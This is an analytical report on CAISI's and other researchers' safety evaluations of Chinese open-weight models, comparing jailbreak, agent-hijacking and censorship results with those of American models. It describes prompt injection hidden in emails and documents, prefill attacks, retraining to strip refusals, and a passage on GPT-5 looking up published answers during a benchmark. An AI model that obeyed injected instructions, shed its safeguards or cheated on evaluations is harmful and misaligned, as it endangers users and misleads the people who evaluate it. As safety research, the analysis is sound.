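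This kind of score measures what a model asserts and is less suited to measuring what it won't discuss, because a bare refusal repeats no talking point. Unless the grader treats refusals separately, a model that refuses every question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown could score better than one that answers most of them honestly but repeats talking points in a few. CAISI also looked only for Chinese government narratives, so the test can't show whether American models are comparably prone to repeating claims that favor the US government.

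China Media Project (2025) also supports the finding about DeepSeek. Citing data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai, it reported that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released up to that time. When asked about politically sensitive topics, especially ones involving China, the model consistently gave template answers in the style of state media. CAISI called this same model DeepSeek's most secure, so a buyer who wants both security against attackers and political openness has to check for each separately.

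In December 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, using a larger set of questions and talking points and adding Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, Kimi aligned with about 26% of the talking points, about the same as R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi's score was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warned that these scores are not directly comparable with the September ones, so the rise from 12% to 26% does not show that Chinese models were becoming more censored.

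American models also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, according to research on GPT-4o and Claude Opus described by Osmonbekov (2026). A study in *Nature* found evidence that text from Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and can influence answers about China. Some of the difference between languages may therefore come from training data rather than a decision to censor. This doesn't explain the gap between Chinese and American models answering in the same language, which is the more useful comparison for judging whether a developer has shaped the answers.

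### Capability and cost

The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's most capable model at the time, on almost every benchmark. CAISI said the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best American model scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%, so the "20%" is a relative difference. The relative difference was above 80% on two cyber benchmarks, Cybench (73.5% to 40.0%) and CVE-Bench (66.7% to 36.7%).

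A small part of GPT-5's lead on Cybench may come from cheating. When CAISI later checked its agent evaluations for cheating, it found three instances in which GPT-5 had used the internet to find a published solution, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so even if the three instances involved three different tasks and GPT-5 would otherwise have failed them all, they would account for at most 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead.

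CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, finding that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it needs more words or more attempts to finish a task. The result depends on the choice of GPT-5-mini for comparison. Daily Security Review writes that CAISI acknowledged the limits of this comparison and that its researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the domains they had tested.

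### The evaluations after September 2025

CAISI has kept testing Chinese models, but it has not published the same kinds of results each time.

| Published | Model | Hijacking and jailbreaks | Party narratives | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| December 12, 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | No | Yes | Yes |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | No | Yes |
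| July 8, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| July 23, 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with the UK's AI Security Institute | No | No | Cyber only |

CAISI's May 2026 report on V4 Pro is the least informative about whether DeepSeek's safeguards had improved. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own benchmark results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. Reversing the earlier finding on cost, the report found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American counterpart, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

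The report contains no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or Party narratives. Some appeared two months later, when CAISI used DeepSeek V4 as a comparison in its assessment of GLM-5.2, but CAISI showed V4's safeguard results only in charts, without stating the rates. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, including V4, and appeared "potentially more robust" than those models against hijacking and jailbreaks. V4 therefore seems to have done worse than GLM-5.2 on all three. CAISI cautioned that DeepSeek's own service might have given different results.

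GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking surprisingly well. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, with four malicious goals and with the instructions hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. It picked the most effective attack for each combination on one set of scenarios and measured the success rate on another, so that luck in choosing the attack could not inflate the result. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious goal and one hiding place, which may be why CAISI wrote "potentially."

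GLM-5.2 also refused most of the overtly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used the best public jailbreak. This open-weight model from a Chinese company was much more resistant than DeepSeek's models had been in the 2025 tests, which is evidence that weak safeguards are not a fixed property of Chinese models.

However, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model receives software with a known vulnerability and tries to build a working attack on it. The tasks included no stated criminal purpose, and CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully stop it from helping with offensive work if the request isn't plainly malicious. GLM-5.2 also still answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models.

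CAISI added that people can remove the refusal behavior from open-weight models, and that it had not tested any model altered this way. Its results measure only what someone can achieve by rewording requests, so they show the minimum misuse to expect. This limitation matters much less for hijacking, because a company that downloads a model to run its own email agent wants the agent to resist instructions from strangers, whereas a criminal who downloads one has every reason to strip out its refusals. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is therefore more durable than its resistance to jailbreaks.

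The latest evaluation in the series, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measured how well the model can carry out cyberattacks, not how readily it refuses to. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models, which the evaluation did not name, averaged 76.2%.

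### From test results to national security

CAISI said in 2025 that the growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and US national security. The risk to developers and consumers follows fairly directly from the hijacking results. The risk to national security needs a longer argument, which neither CAISI nor Congress has set out step by step. It seems to need at least these premises:

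1. Americans use the models widely, including in places where a failure would be serious.
2. The models are easier to hijack and jailbreak than American ones, and they repeat Party narratives more often.
3. These weaknesses persist in the products that people actually use.
4. The models are capable enough for the weaknesses to cause serious harm.
5. The harm would threaten the country as a whole, and not only particular companies and users.

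CAISI's tests support the claim about the models' weaknesses well, at least for DeepSeek's 2025 models. They support it only in broad terms for V4, and GLM-5.2 is a partial exception if the claim is extended to Chinese models in general.

CAISI's evidence is weaker on how widely Americans use the models. It pointed to the rapid growth in downloads, but a download does not show who is running a model or for what. CAISI's figures on Kimi K2 Thinking also imply that OpenAI's gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads as R1 a month after release. Kimi had a tenth as many as R1 at that age and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

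Better evidence came in November 2026. In a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These findings establish commercial use, but not that the models run anything on which national security depends. The difficulty of tracking this use also makes it hard to assess.

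CAISI did not test finished products, so it can't say how far the weaknesses persist in them. Eric Hartford, a critic of the evaluation, distinguishes between people who use DeepSeek's own app, people who run the weights themselves and people who use the model through another company's servers. Only the app's users send their data to DeepSeek in China, a concern that CAISI's tests did not measure. For the other two groups, whoever runs the model decides which guardrails to add.

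The House committees argue that when companies adapt and rename a Chinese model and build it into other products, the weights carry the original model's training and behavior, including its weaknesses, into each product. That is plausible as a general tendency but too strong as a rule. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China. A model researchers derived from it said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities." A product's behavior can therefore differ from the original model's, so testers need to test the product itself.

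CAISI presented DeepSeek's models as both well behind American ones and a danger to national security. These claims are in tension when the danger is misuse, because a weaker model gives a criminal less help. Jack Clark of Anthropic saw no materially new national security risk in the R1 models for that reason, even though they refused few requests. There is no real tension when the danger is hijacking, because even a mediocre agent can leak a password.

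The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more concerned about R1. Its *Red Lines* report noted that R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, above a human average of 22.6%, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The score shows knowledge that could be used in both medicine and weapons work. It does not show that R1 could guide someone through making a weapon, and it is compatible with Clark's judgment about material new risk.

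The case for serious harm became much stronger in 2026, mainly in cybersecurity. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee added that anyone could remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

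They also cited the breach of several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly carried out with a Chinese-made, open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is much more direct evidence of harm than any benchmark score, but it doesn't show how much the model's weak safeguards contributed. The tool was built for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system to find its flaws, and such requests don't necessarily look malicious. GLM-5.2 refused most openly criminal requests but helped with every penetration-testing task that CAISI gave it.

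None of CAISI's published findings bears directly on whether harm to particular companies and users would amount to harm to the country. CAISI did not report finding a hidden backdoor or any action by the Chinese government, and it measured how often models repeat Party narratives but not whether readers come to believe them. The House committees base their argument on dependence, comparing Chinese AI models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that American carriers installed despite warnings and that Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove. Dependence could give Beijing leverage even if the models were perfectly secure, so jailbreak and hijacking rates neither support nor weaken this argument. CAISI's finding that V4 Pro often costs less than its closest American counterpart is more relevant, because dependence would begin with a low price.

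The committees also argue that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. In CrowdStrike's study, for example, R1 wrote worse code only when the researchers mentioned particular customers. But the possibility of undetected problems is not by itself evidence that a given model has them. CrowdStrike's finding does count as evidence, because the researchers said what they were looking for and then measured it.

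People who accept much of this argument disagree about what to do. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. In Huxiu's translation, the think tank's report calls on the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of risks such as jailbreaks and hijacking within 72 hours of every major release.

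Three days is very little time for that work. CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro seven days after the model's release, and that evaluation did not cover security. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 took about three weeks. Testers in a hurry would probably rely on publicly known attacks, but none of those hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI discovered that the model was less secure than the closed American models only by also searching for new attacks.

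## The case that open weights and thin safety training explain the gap

One can accept all of the security firms' and CAISI's measurements and still doubt that the gap has much to do with China. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so testers could run its models without a filter, and it seems to have put little work into training them to refuse harmful requests. A French or American company that did the same would presumably get similar results.

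This view can be tested. American open-weight models should do about as badly as DeepSeek's if openness explains the weakness, while carefully trained open models from any country should do well if the cause is thin safety training.

### How much 50 requests can show

Cisco's January 2025 test included an American open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. R1 gave in on all 50 requests and Llama on 48.

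Cisco drew its 50 requests at random from 400, and another sample might have given different results. If R1's true failure rate is p, it fails all 50 requests with probability p⁵⁰, which is 2.5% when p is about 0.93. The 95% confidence interval for R1's failure rate therefore runs from about 93% to 100%. Llama's runs from about 86% to 99.5%, so the two overlap heavily.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two equally vulnerable models would produce a split at least this uneven. R1 and Llama together resisted two requests out of 100. If they were equally vulnerable, the model that resisted the first would also resist the second with probability 49/99, or about 0.5. Chance would produce a split this uneven about half the time, so the result is no evidence that R1 was more vulnerable than Llama.

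The same calculation for GPT-4o, which resisted seven requests, gives a probability of about 0.01. R1 was probably somewhat worse than GPT-4o, although the evidence is borderline after allowing for the five comparisons in Cisco's test. R1 was clearly worse than o1-preview, which complied with 13 requests and whose interval runs from about 15% to 40%. Chance would almost never produce such a gap between equally vulnerable models.

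None of this shows that R1 and Llama were equally safe. Another model would have had to resist at least six requests to differ significantly from R1 at the usual 5% level, so a test of this size would miss a true gap of ten points more than half the time. An attack that succeeds almost every time is also a poor way to rank models by safety. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for grader errors or the choice of attack.

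*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reverses Cisco's figures, so its readers could not see how close the models were. It states that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent of harmful prompts" and Gemini 64%, but those are the rates at which Cisco's attack succeeded. GPT-4o blocked 14% and Gemini 36%.

### What the academic studies found

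A team at two Spanish universities ran a larger test and found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, they used software to generate 1,260 unsafe requests, spread evenly over 14 topics, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and the researchers checked by hand those it marked unsafe or uncertain. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 (12%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%).

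The full R1 was too large for the team's server, so they tested a distilled 70B version, which is Meta's Llama retrained on R1's outputs. OpenAI's system also blocked 565 of the requests, apparently before they reached o3-mini. If o3-mini had answered those requests unsafely at the distilled model's overall rate, its total of unsafe answers would have risen from 15 to about 83, and the gap would have shrunk from tenfold to less than twofold. This is a rough guess, but it shows how much of the reported gap could come from the filter.

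In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose their models more carefully, comparing R1 with Llama 3.3, an American open-weight model only weeks older. They also tested Llama 3.3 before and after distillation from R1. The team came from two University of California campuses and Cisco's research arm, and Cisco partly funded the work. The table gives the share of unsafe or successful attempts, so higher is worse.

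| Test | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 distilled from R1 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 47.1% | 54.0% | 48.4% | 29.9% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% | 92.6% | 19.1% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 29.6% | 56.8% | 50.4% | 4.6% |
| Phishing a simulated victim | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% |
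| Prompt injection | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 15.5% |

R1 did about as well as Llama 3.3 on the first test and better on jailbreaks, but clearly worse on cyberattacks, code and prompt injection. So an American open-weight model of the same period shared much, but not all, of R1's weakness. Both were far behind o3-mini. Zhou and colleagues conceded they couldn't explain o3-mini's lead, because OpenAI does not disclose all of its safety mechanisms.

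Chinese researchers also tested DeepSeek's models, in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Most of them worked at Beihang University, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese security company 360, and one co-author worked in Singapore. They wrote 3,100 test cases based on a Chinese standard for AI services, in Chinese and English versions. Without jailbreaks, R1's average rate of unsafe answers over four categories was 22% in Chinese and 62% in English. V3's was 9% in Chinese and 13% in English.

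The paper reports an average gap of 21.7 points between the languages, but nearly all of it comes from R1, which has a gap of 40 points compared with four for V3. The standard also counts violations of "core socialist values" as unsafe, and a Western reader might not object to all of those answers. Without that category, R1's averages are 25% and 63%, so its gap changes little.

Ying and colleagues also compared DeepSeek with other Chinese developers. The success rate of jailbreak attacks was on average 66.8 percentage points higher against V3 than against the other ordinary Chinese chat models, and only 1.9% against Tencent's Hunyuan. The researchers suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training may have "neglected safety alignment considerations." Cisco made a similar guess, and neither group tested it. The rival chat models were hosted services, so filters may have helped block the attacks.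 Even so, the result is some evidence against treating weak safeguards as a Chinese trait.

Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telephone company, obtained the most favorable result for R1 in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They asked R1 and V3 risky questions in Chinese. R1 refused 67.6% of them and V3 refused 59.8%. The researchers classed 0.43% of V3's answers as harmful and none of R1's.

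Within a few weeks, R1 scored 100% for harm in Cisco's test and 0% in China Unicom's. Cisco used English requests and searched for a jailbreak for each one, while China Unicom asked its questions in Chinese and defined harm differently. R1 did less well on China Unicom's multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content, answering 71.4% correctly against V3's 84.2%. Most of the other models in that study were older Chinese ones, so it cannot show how R1 compared with its American rivals.

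### How reasoning training could weaken refusals

Several of these researchers suspected that training a model to reason makes it less safe. Comparing R1 with V3 partly tests this, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. In the table below, higher numbers are again worse.

| Tester | Test | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Requests that break laws or policies | 48.4% | 61.2% |
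| Zhou and colleagues | Requests for help with cyberattacks | 92.6% | 85.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Jailbreaks | 73.9% | 84.6% |
| Ying and colleagues | Direct requests in Chinese | 22% | 9% |
| Ying and colleagues | Direct requests in English | 62% | 13% |
| Ying and colleagues | Jailbreaks | Typically 80–95% | Often 95–100% |
| China Unicom | Risky questions not refused | 32.4% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek, no filter | Direct requests | 25.2% | 17.6% |
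| DeepSeek, no filter | Jailbreaks | 85.9% | 36.4% |

R1 is worse in five rows and V3 is worse in four. The testers roughly agree on how vulnerable R1 is to jailbreaks but not on how vulnerable V3 is, and only DeepSeek found that V3 resisted most of them. The testers used different jailbreaks, which may explain the disagreement. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found R1 substantially less safe than V3, but that result does not hold on every test.

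Distillation provides a cleaner before-and-after comparison. After training on R1's outputs, Llama 3.3 became less safe on five of Zhou and colleagues' six tests, with jailbreaks the exception. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a large study from the Chinese company Huawei, also found that models distilled from R1 were consistently less safe than the models they started from. These results show that training on reasoning text can weaken refusals, but R1 itself may not have lost refusals this way, because DeepSeek also trained it by rewarding good results.

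Distillation can weaken a model's robustness against adversarial inputs as well as its refusals. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 120 models by researchers in Qatar, found that a score for this robustness fell from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. The researchers attributed the drop to a kind of distillation in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs but gets no correction on its own outputs.

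The erosion may happen in the reasoning R1 writes before it answers. An ordinary chat model usually refuses a harmful request at once, but Zhou and colleagues found that R1's written reasoning usually determines whether it refuses. In some failures, the reasoning never addressed safety. In others, it did but was misled by the wording of the jailbreak, or it correctly identified the danger and R1 complied anyway.

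*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the same kind of failure in models that nobody had attacked. After training on harmless reasoning problems, models became more willing to comply in general, and their reasoning made harmful requests seem less harmful than they were. A small amount of training on safety reasoning largely reversed these effects while preserving the models' reasoning ability.

Visible reasoning can also contain harmful detail even when the final answer is a refusal. When Zhou and colleagues asked R1 about breaking into the United Nations' computer networks, it listed possible methods in its reasoning and then declined to help. On the code tests, 49.6% of R1's final answers were safe, but only 38.9% of its reasoning was.

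DeepSeek's own HarmBench results suggest that this leak matters a great deal. Without a filter, R1 scored 35% for safety when the grader saw its reasoning and 58% when the reasoning was hidden, while V3 scored 67%. R1's visible reasoning therefore accounts for 23 of the 32 points between the two models, and its answers account for the other nine. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning, which probably helps the model's score in any test that counts reasoning as part of the response.

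Reasoning doesn't have to make a model less safe, however. Li and colleagues tested 32 open-weight models with 56 jailbreak techniques, and the three safest were all reasoning models. The researchers counted a response as safe only if both the reasoning and the answer were safe. They concluded that reasoning can improve safety because it gives a model a chance to reconsider a request.

The better explanation is probably reasoning training with too little safety training alongside it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* states that R1 did not undergo extensive safety training. DeepSeek did do some, and reports using 12,000 questions about harmlessness in R1's reinforcement learning. In an earlier stage, it trained the model on about 800,000 examples, which it sorts into math, code, science, logic and general material, with no separate category for safety.

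Others have since given R1 the safety training it lacked. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), China Unicom's researchers gave R1 and its six distilled versions extra safety training, which made them safer with no notable loss of reasoning ability. Huawei and Zhejiang University also produced a safer R1, which they say blocks nearly all common threats, according to TechRepublic. If outsiders could make R1 safer by training its finished weights, DeepSeek's own training methods did not make a safe R1 impossible. A commenter on Cisco's post made a similar point, objecting to the word "compromised" because DeepSeek had more likely just put little emphasis on safety.

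### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI released open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. They are the best test of whether openness explains DeepSeek's results, because anyone can download them as freely as R1.

Li and colleagues ranked the smaller gpt-oss model safest of the 32 models they tested and the larger model third. The three most vulnerable families were the distilled R1 models, older models from the French company Mistral, and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The researchers worked for a Chinese company that makes its own models, so they had no obvious reason to favor OpenAI. They also reported that Huawei's openPangu was less safe than a Llama model more than a year older.

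CAISI probably found gpt-oss robust too, although its announcement gives only the American models' average compliance rate under jailbreak, which was 8%. If this is a simple average of all four models that CAISI evaluated, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of requests, even if the other three refused everything. TechRepublic's range for the American models would lower that maximum to 12%. Both limits are far below R1-0528's 94%.

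A developer can therefore publish its weights and still train a model that refuses most harmful requests, so open weights alone cannot explain DeepSeek's results. The gpt-oss models do have weaknesses. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco's study of eight open-weight models, included the smaller one and found that attacks over several messages worked two to ten times as often as single-message attacks.

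Thin safety training is a better-supported explanation for the gap than open weights. It predicts that some models from each country will do well on safety tests and others will do poorly, and testers have found this.

- In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek-V3.2 9.6% of the time, compared with 30.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and over 30% for Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 did best of these, at 4.3%.
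- *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared four Chinese models on a Chinese benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers 23.6% of the time, and models from Alibaba and the Shanghai company MiniMax gave substantially fewer.
- CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was moderately robust to public jailbreaks.

Safety also varies among DeepSeek's own models. *ForesightSafety Bench* includes V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek built for maximum reasoning performance. Jailbreaks worked on it 45.3% of the time, nearly five times as often as on the standard V3.2. Without a jailbreak, attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time on Speciale and 0.3% on V3.2. The two models share a developer, a country and a policy of open weights, so the difference can be explained by their training but not by any of those factors. The erosion account would predict that Speciale is the less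 safe of the two.

### If anyone can remove the safeguards

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing, as CAISI pointed out about GLM-5.2 and OpenAI acknowledges about gpt-oss. These refusal rates might therefore not matter much.

In the Huawei study, Li and colleagues used an attack that required no retraining. It depends on controlling how the model's response begins, which most chatbots don't allow but anyone running the weights can do. The attack raised the success rate against ByteDance's model, which might have looked nearly perfect on an ordinary jailbreak test, from 0.6% to 96.5%.

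A refusal rate of 6% or 92% gives a government very little information about what a determined criminal could do with an open-weight model, because the criminal can remove the refusals. It is more useful to test what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss by retraining the model for harmful uses, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). It concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what the most capable models could already do. Although OpenAI was judging its own product, its test addressed the right risk.

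OpenAI had also filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data. Filtering is harder to undo than a refusal, because someone who removes the refusals still has to supply the missing knowledge. The claim that any safeguard can be removed is therefore a little too strong.

Refusal rates still matter when the attacker cannot modify the weights, as with a bank's chatbot or an email agent. They also matter because many casual misusers will not bother to retrain a model. Cisco, which sells guardrails, argues that even open models trained for safety need further external controls.

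### What a fair comparison would hold constant

To find out why DeepSeek's models did badly, a tester would need to compare them with models that are similar apart from the suspected cause. Most published comparisons use models that also differ in at least one other important way.

| Comparison | Both open-weight? | Similar release dates? | Similar guardrails? | Result (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
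| Distilled R1 and o3-mini, Spanish team | No | Yes | No | 12% and 1.2% |
| R1 and o1-preview, Cisco | No | Within months | Unclear | 100% and 26% |
| R1 and Llama 3.1, Cisco | Yes | Six months apart | Probably | 100% and 96% |
| R1 and Llama 3.3, Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Probably | 73.9% and 82.1% |
| R1-0528 and American models, CAISI | Mostly not | Within months | Probably not | 94% and 8% |

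The gap is large in the three rows that compare an open model with mostly closed ones, and small or reversed in the two that compare open models with each other. Openness is no longer a tenable explanation for the gap after gpt-oss, though it was a reasonable one on the evidence of early 2025 alone.

Release dates matter because American models seem to have improved considerably between Cisco's test and CAISI's. Comparing an old DeepSeek model with a new American one would measure both this progress and any difference between the developers. Release dates don't explain DeepSeek's poor results in CAISI's test, though. DeepSeek released V3.1 in the same month as gpt-oss and GPT-5, and CAISI considered V3.1 less secure than the older R1-0528.

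Language may matter as much as any of these. Ying and colleagues' results imply that a tester who used only English would find R1 nearly three times as unsafe as one who asked the same questions in Chinese. Western firms mostly tested in English and China Unicom tested in Chinese, so both could report honestly and still give readers opposite impressions. The English figure matters most for an American company.

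Such a company may not want a comparison that holds everything constant, since the difference in guardrails is part of its choice. CAISI's method becomes misleading only when someone uses the gap to argue that Chinese developers make unsafe models. The closest published match for testing that claim would be V3.1 against gpt-oss, two open-weight models from August 2025, with no filter on either and the same requests in the same languages. CAISI evaluated both models, but its announcement gives no separate jailbreak rate for either.

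## The case that politics and commerce shaped how the results were presented

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's announcement of its DeepSeek evaluation to argue against foreign AI in general. He called the work a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." Critics replied that the whole exercise was political. That could mean that officials and companies exaggerated sound results, for which there is good evidence, or that their interests distorted the results themselves, for which there is much less.

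### An evaluation made to order

CAISI chose DeepSeek partly on policy grounds, and its mission gives it a reason to welcome bad results for a Chinese competitor. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the agency to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI. CAISI must also guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

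Congress was also pressing the Commerce Department about DeepSeek. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP called the company a "profound threat" to national security. On August 1, senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models and the risk to Americans' data (Office of Senator Young, 2025). They cited press reports that US officials believed DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

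CAISI published two months later, and members of Congress immediately put the results to use. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped they would win bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, described the spread of Chinese models as "like Huawei on steroids." The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, treated the results as a measure of competition between nations. Its *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) opens by saying that the United States appears to be winning, for now.

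LaHood's bill does not match the evidence well. Banning DeepSeek from government devices mainly addresses the company's own app and the data it sends to China, whereas CAISI tested downloaded weights on its own servers. The hijacking results would matter to a federal office that built an email agent on those weights, but they have little relevance to an employee with the app on a phone.

### Where the announcement outran the tests

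Several statements in the announcement are broader than the findings that support them.

| Statement in the announcement | What CAISI found |
|---|---|
| "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models" | One American model cost 35% less than one DeepSeek model, on average |
| Relying on "foreign AI" is dangerous (Lutnick) | Weaknesses in three models from one Chinese company |
| The weakness shows that reliance is "dangerous" (Lutnick) | The shortcomings "may pose a risk" |
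| "American AI dominates" (Lutnick) | The best American model won on almost every benchmark |

CAISI's own scores allow a check on the last row. For each benchmark, CAISI compared V3.1 with whichever American model did best, sometimes GPT-5 and sometimes Opus 4. This is a sensible way to compare V3.1 with the American frontier, but not with American models in general. In its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI published the scores of individual models on eight benchmarks. V3.1 beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on six of them and Opus 4 on three. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 came within 1.2 points of the best American score. Lutnick also used the phrase "trailing far behind," which is fair for cybersecurity but wrong for general knowledge.

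According to Daily Security Review, the full evaluation was more careful than the announcement. The researchers called their findings preliminary and wanted later work to cover more ways of deploying the models. They also noted that developers' published scores tended to be higher than their own, which they attributed to differences in agent setups, computing budgets and chance, without suggesting dishonesty. The announcement mentioned none of this. Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's new V3.2. That is hardly CAISI's fault, since any evaluation of a company that updates its models this often will be slightly out of date, but Lutnick spoke of "DeepSeek" without naming a version.

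### Hartford's critique

Eric Hartford, who develops open models, published the most detailed attack on the evaluation, which he called "a political hit piece disguised as science." He discloses that he makes "uncensored" models, so he too has an interest in how the public sees models with weak safeguards.

His main argument is that CAISI found no backdoor, spyware or data theft in DeepSeek's weights. He invites readers to run the model on their own machines and confirm from the network traffic that no data leaves. He is right, and a Stanford group with no stake in uncensored models broadly agrees. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems and wrote that running a model locally greatly reduces the risk to data.

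CAISI's announcement, however, does not allege a backdoor. Hartford's complaint fits other documents better. The House select committee combined an app that "siphons data" to China and a model that censors its answers in a single sentence, though these are separate problems with separate remedies. CSIS, the think tank that had reversed Cisco's figures, warned that DeepSeek's design lets users alter its safety mechanisms, but this is true of every open-weight model, including Meta's Llama. The warning presents an ordinary feature of open models as a Chinese threat, which is what Hartford objects to.

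Hartford's essay lists four things that CAISI "actually found": easier jailbreaks, some Chinese government perspectives, slightly worse benchmark scores and higher costs. The essay's most serious gap is that this list omits agent hijacking, which is probably CAISI's most important security finding. Hartford's network test would not reveal hijacking either. A model with no connection to anything can't leak a password, but an email agent has to be connected to email. If a stranger's message gets the agent to send out login codes, the stranger receives them even though the model never contacts DeepSeek.

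Some of his other charges are mistaken:

- Hartford writes that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. It included gpt-oss, which he himself mentions a few paragraphs earlier, calling it "hilariously easy to jailbreak." The Huawei researchers who tested 32 open-weight models ranked the two gpt-oss models first and third for safety.
- He describes the cost finding as a price per token with no method behind it. CAISI compared the cost of reaching a similar level of performance, which is a different quantity and a more useful one to a buyer.

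His stronger objection is that CAISI looked for Chinese government narratives but never for American ones. He also attributes the jailbreak gap to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training. This is the best-supported explanation, but by offering it he concedes that the gap is real.

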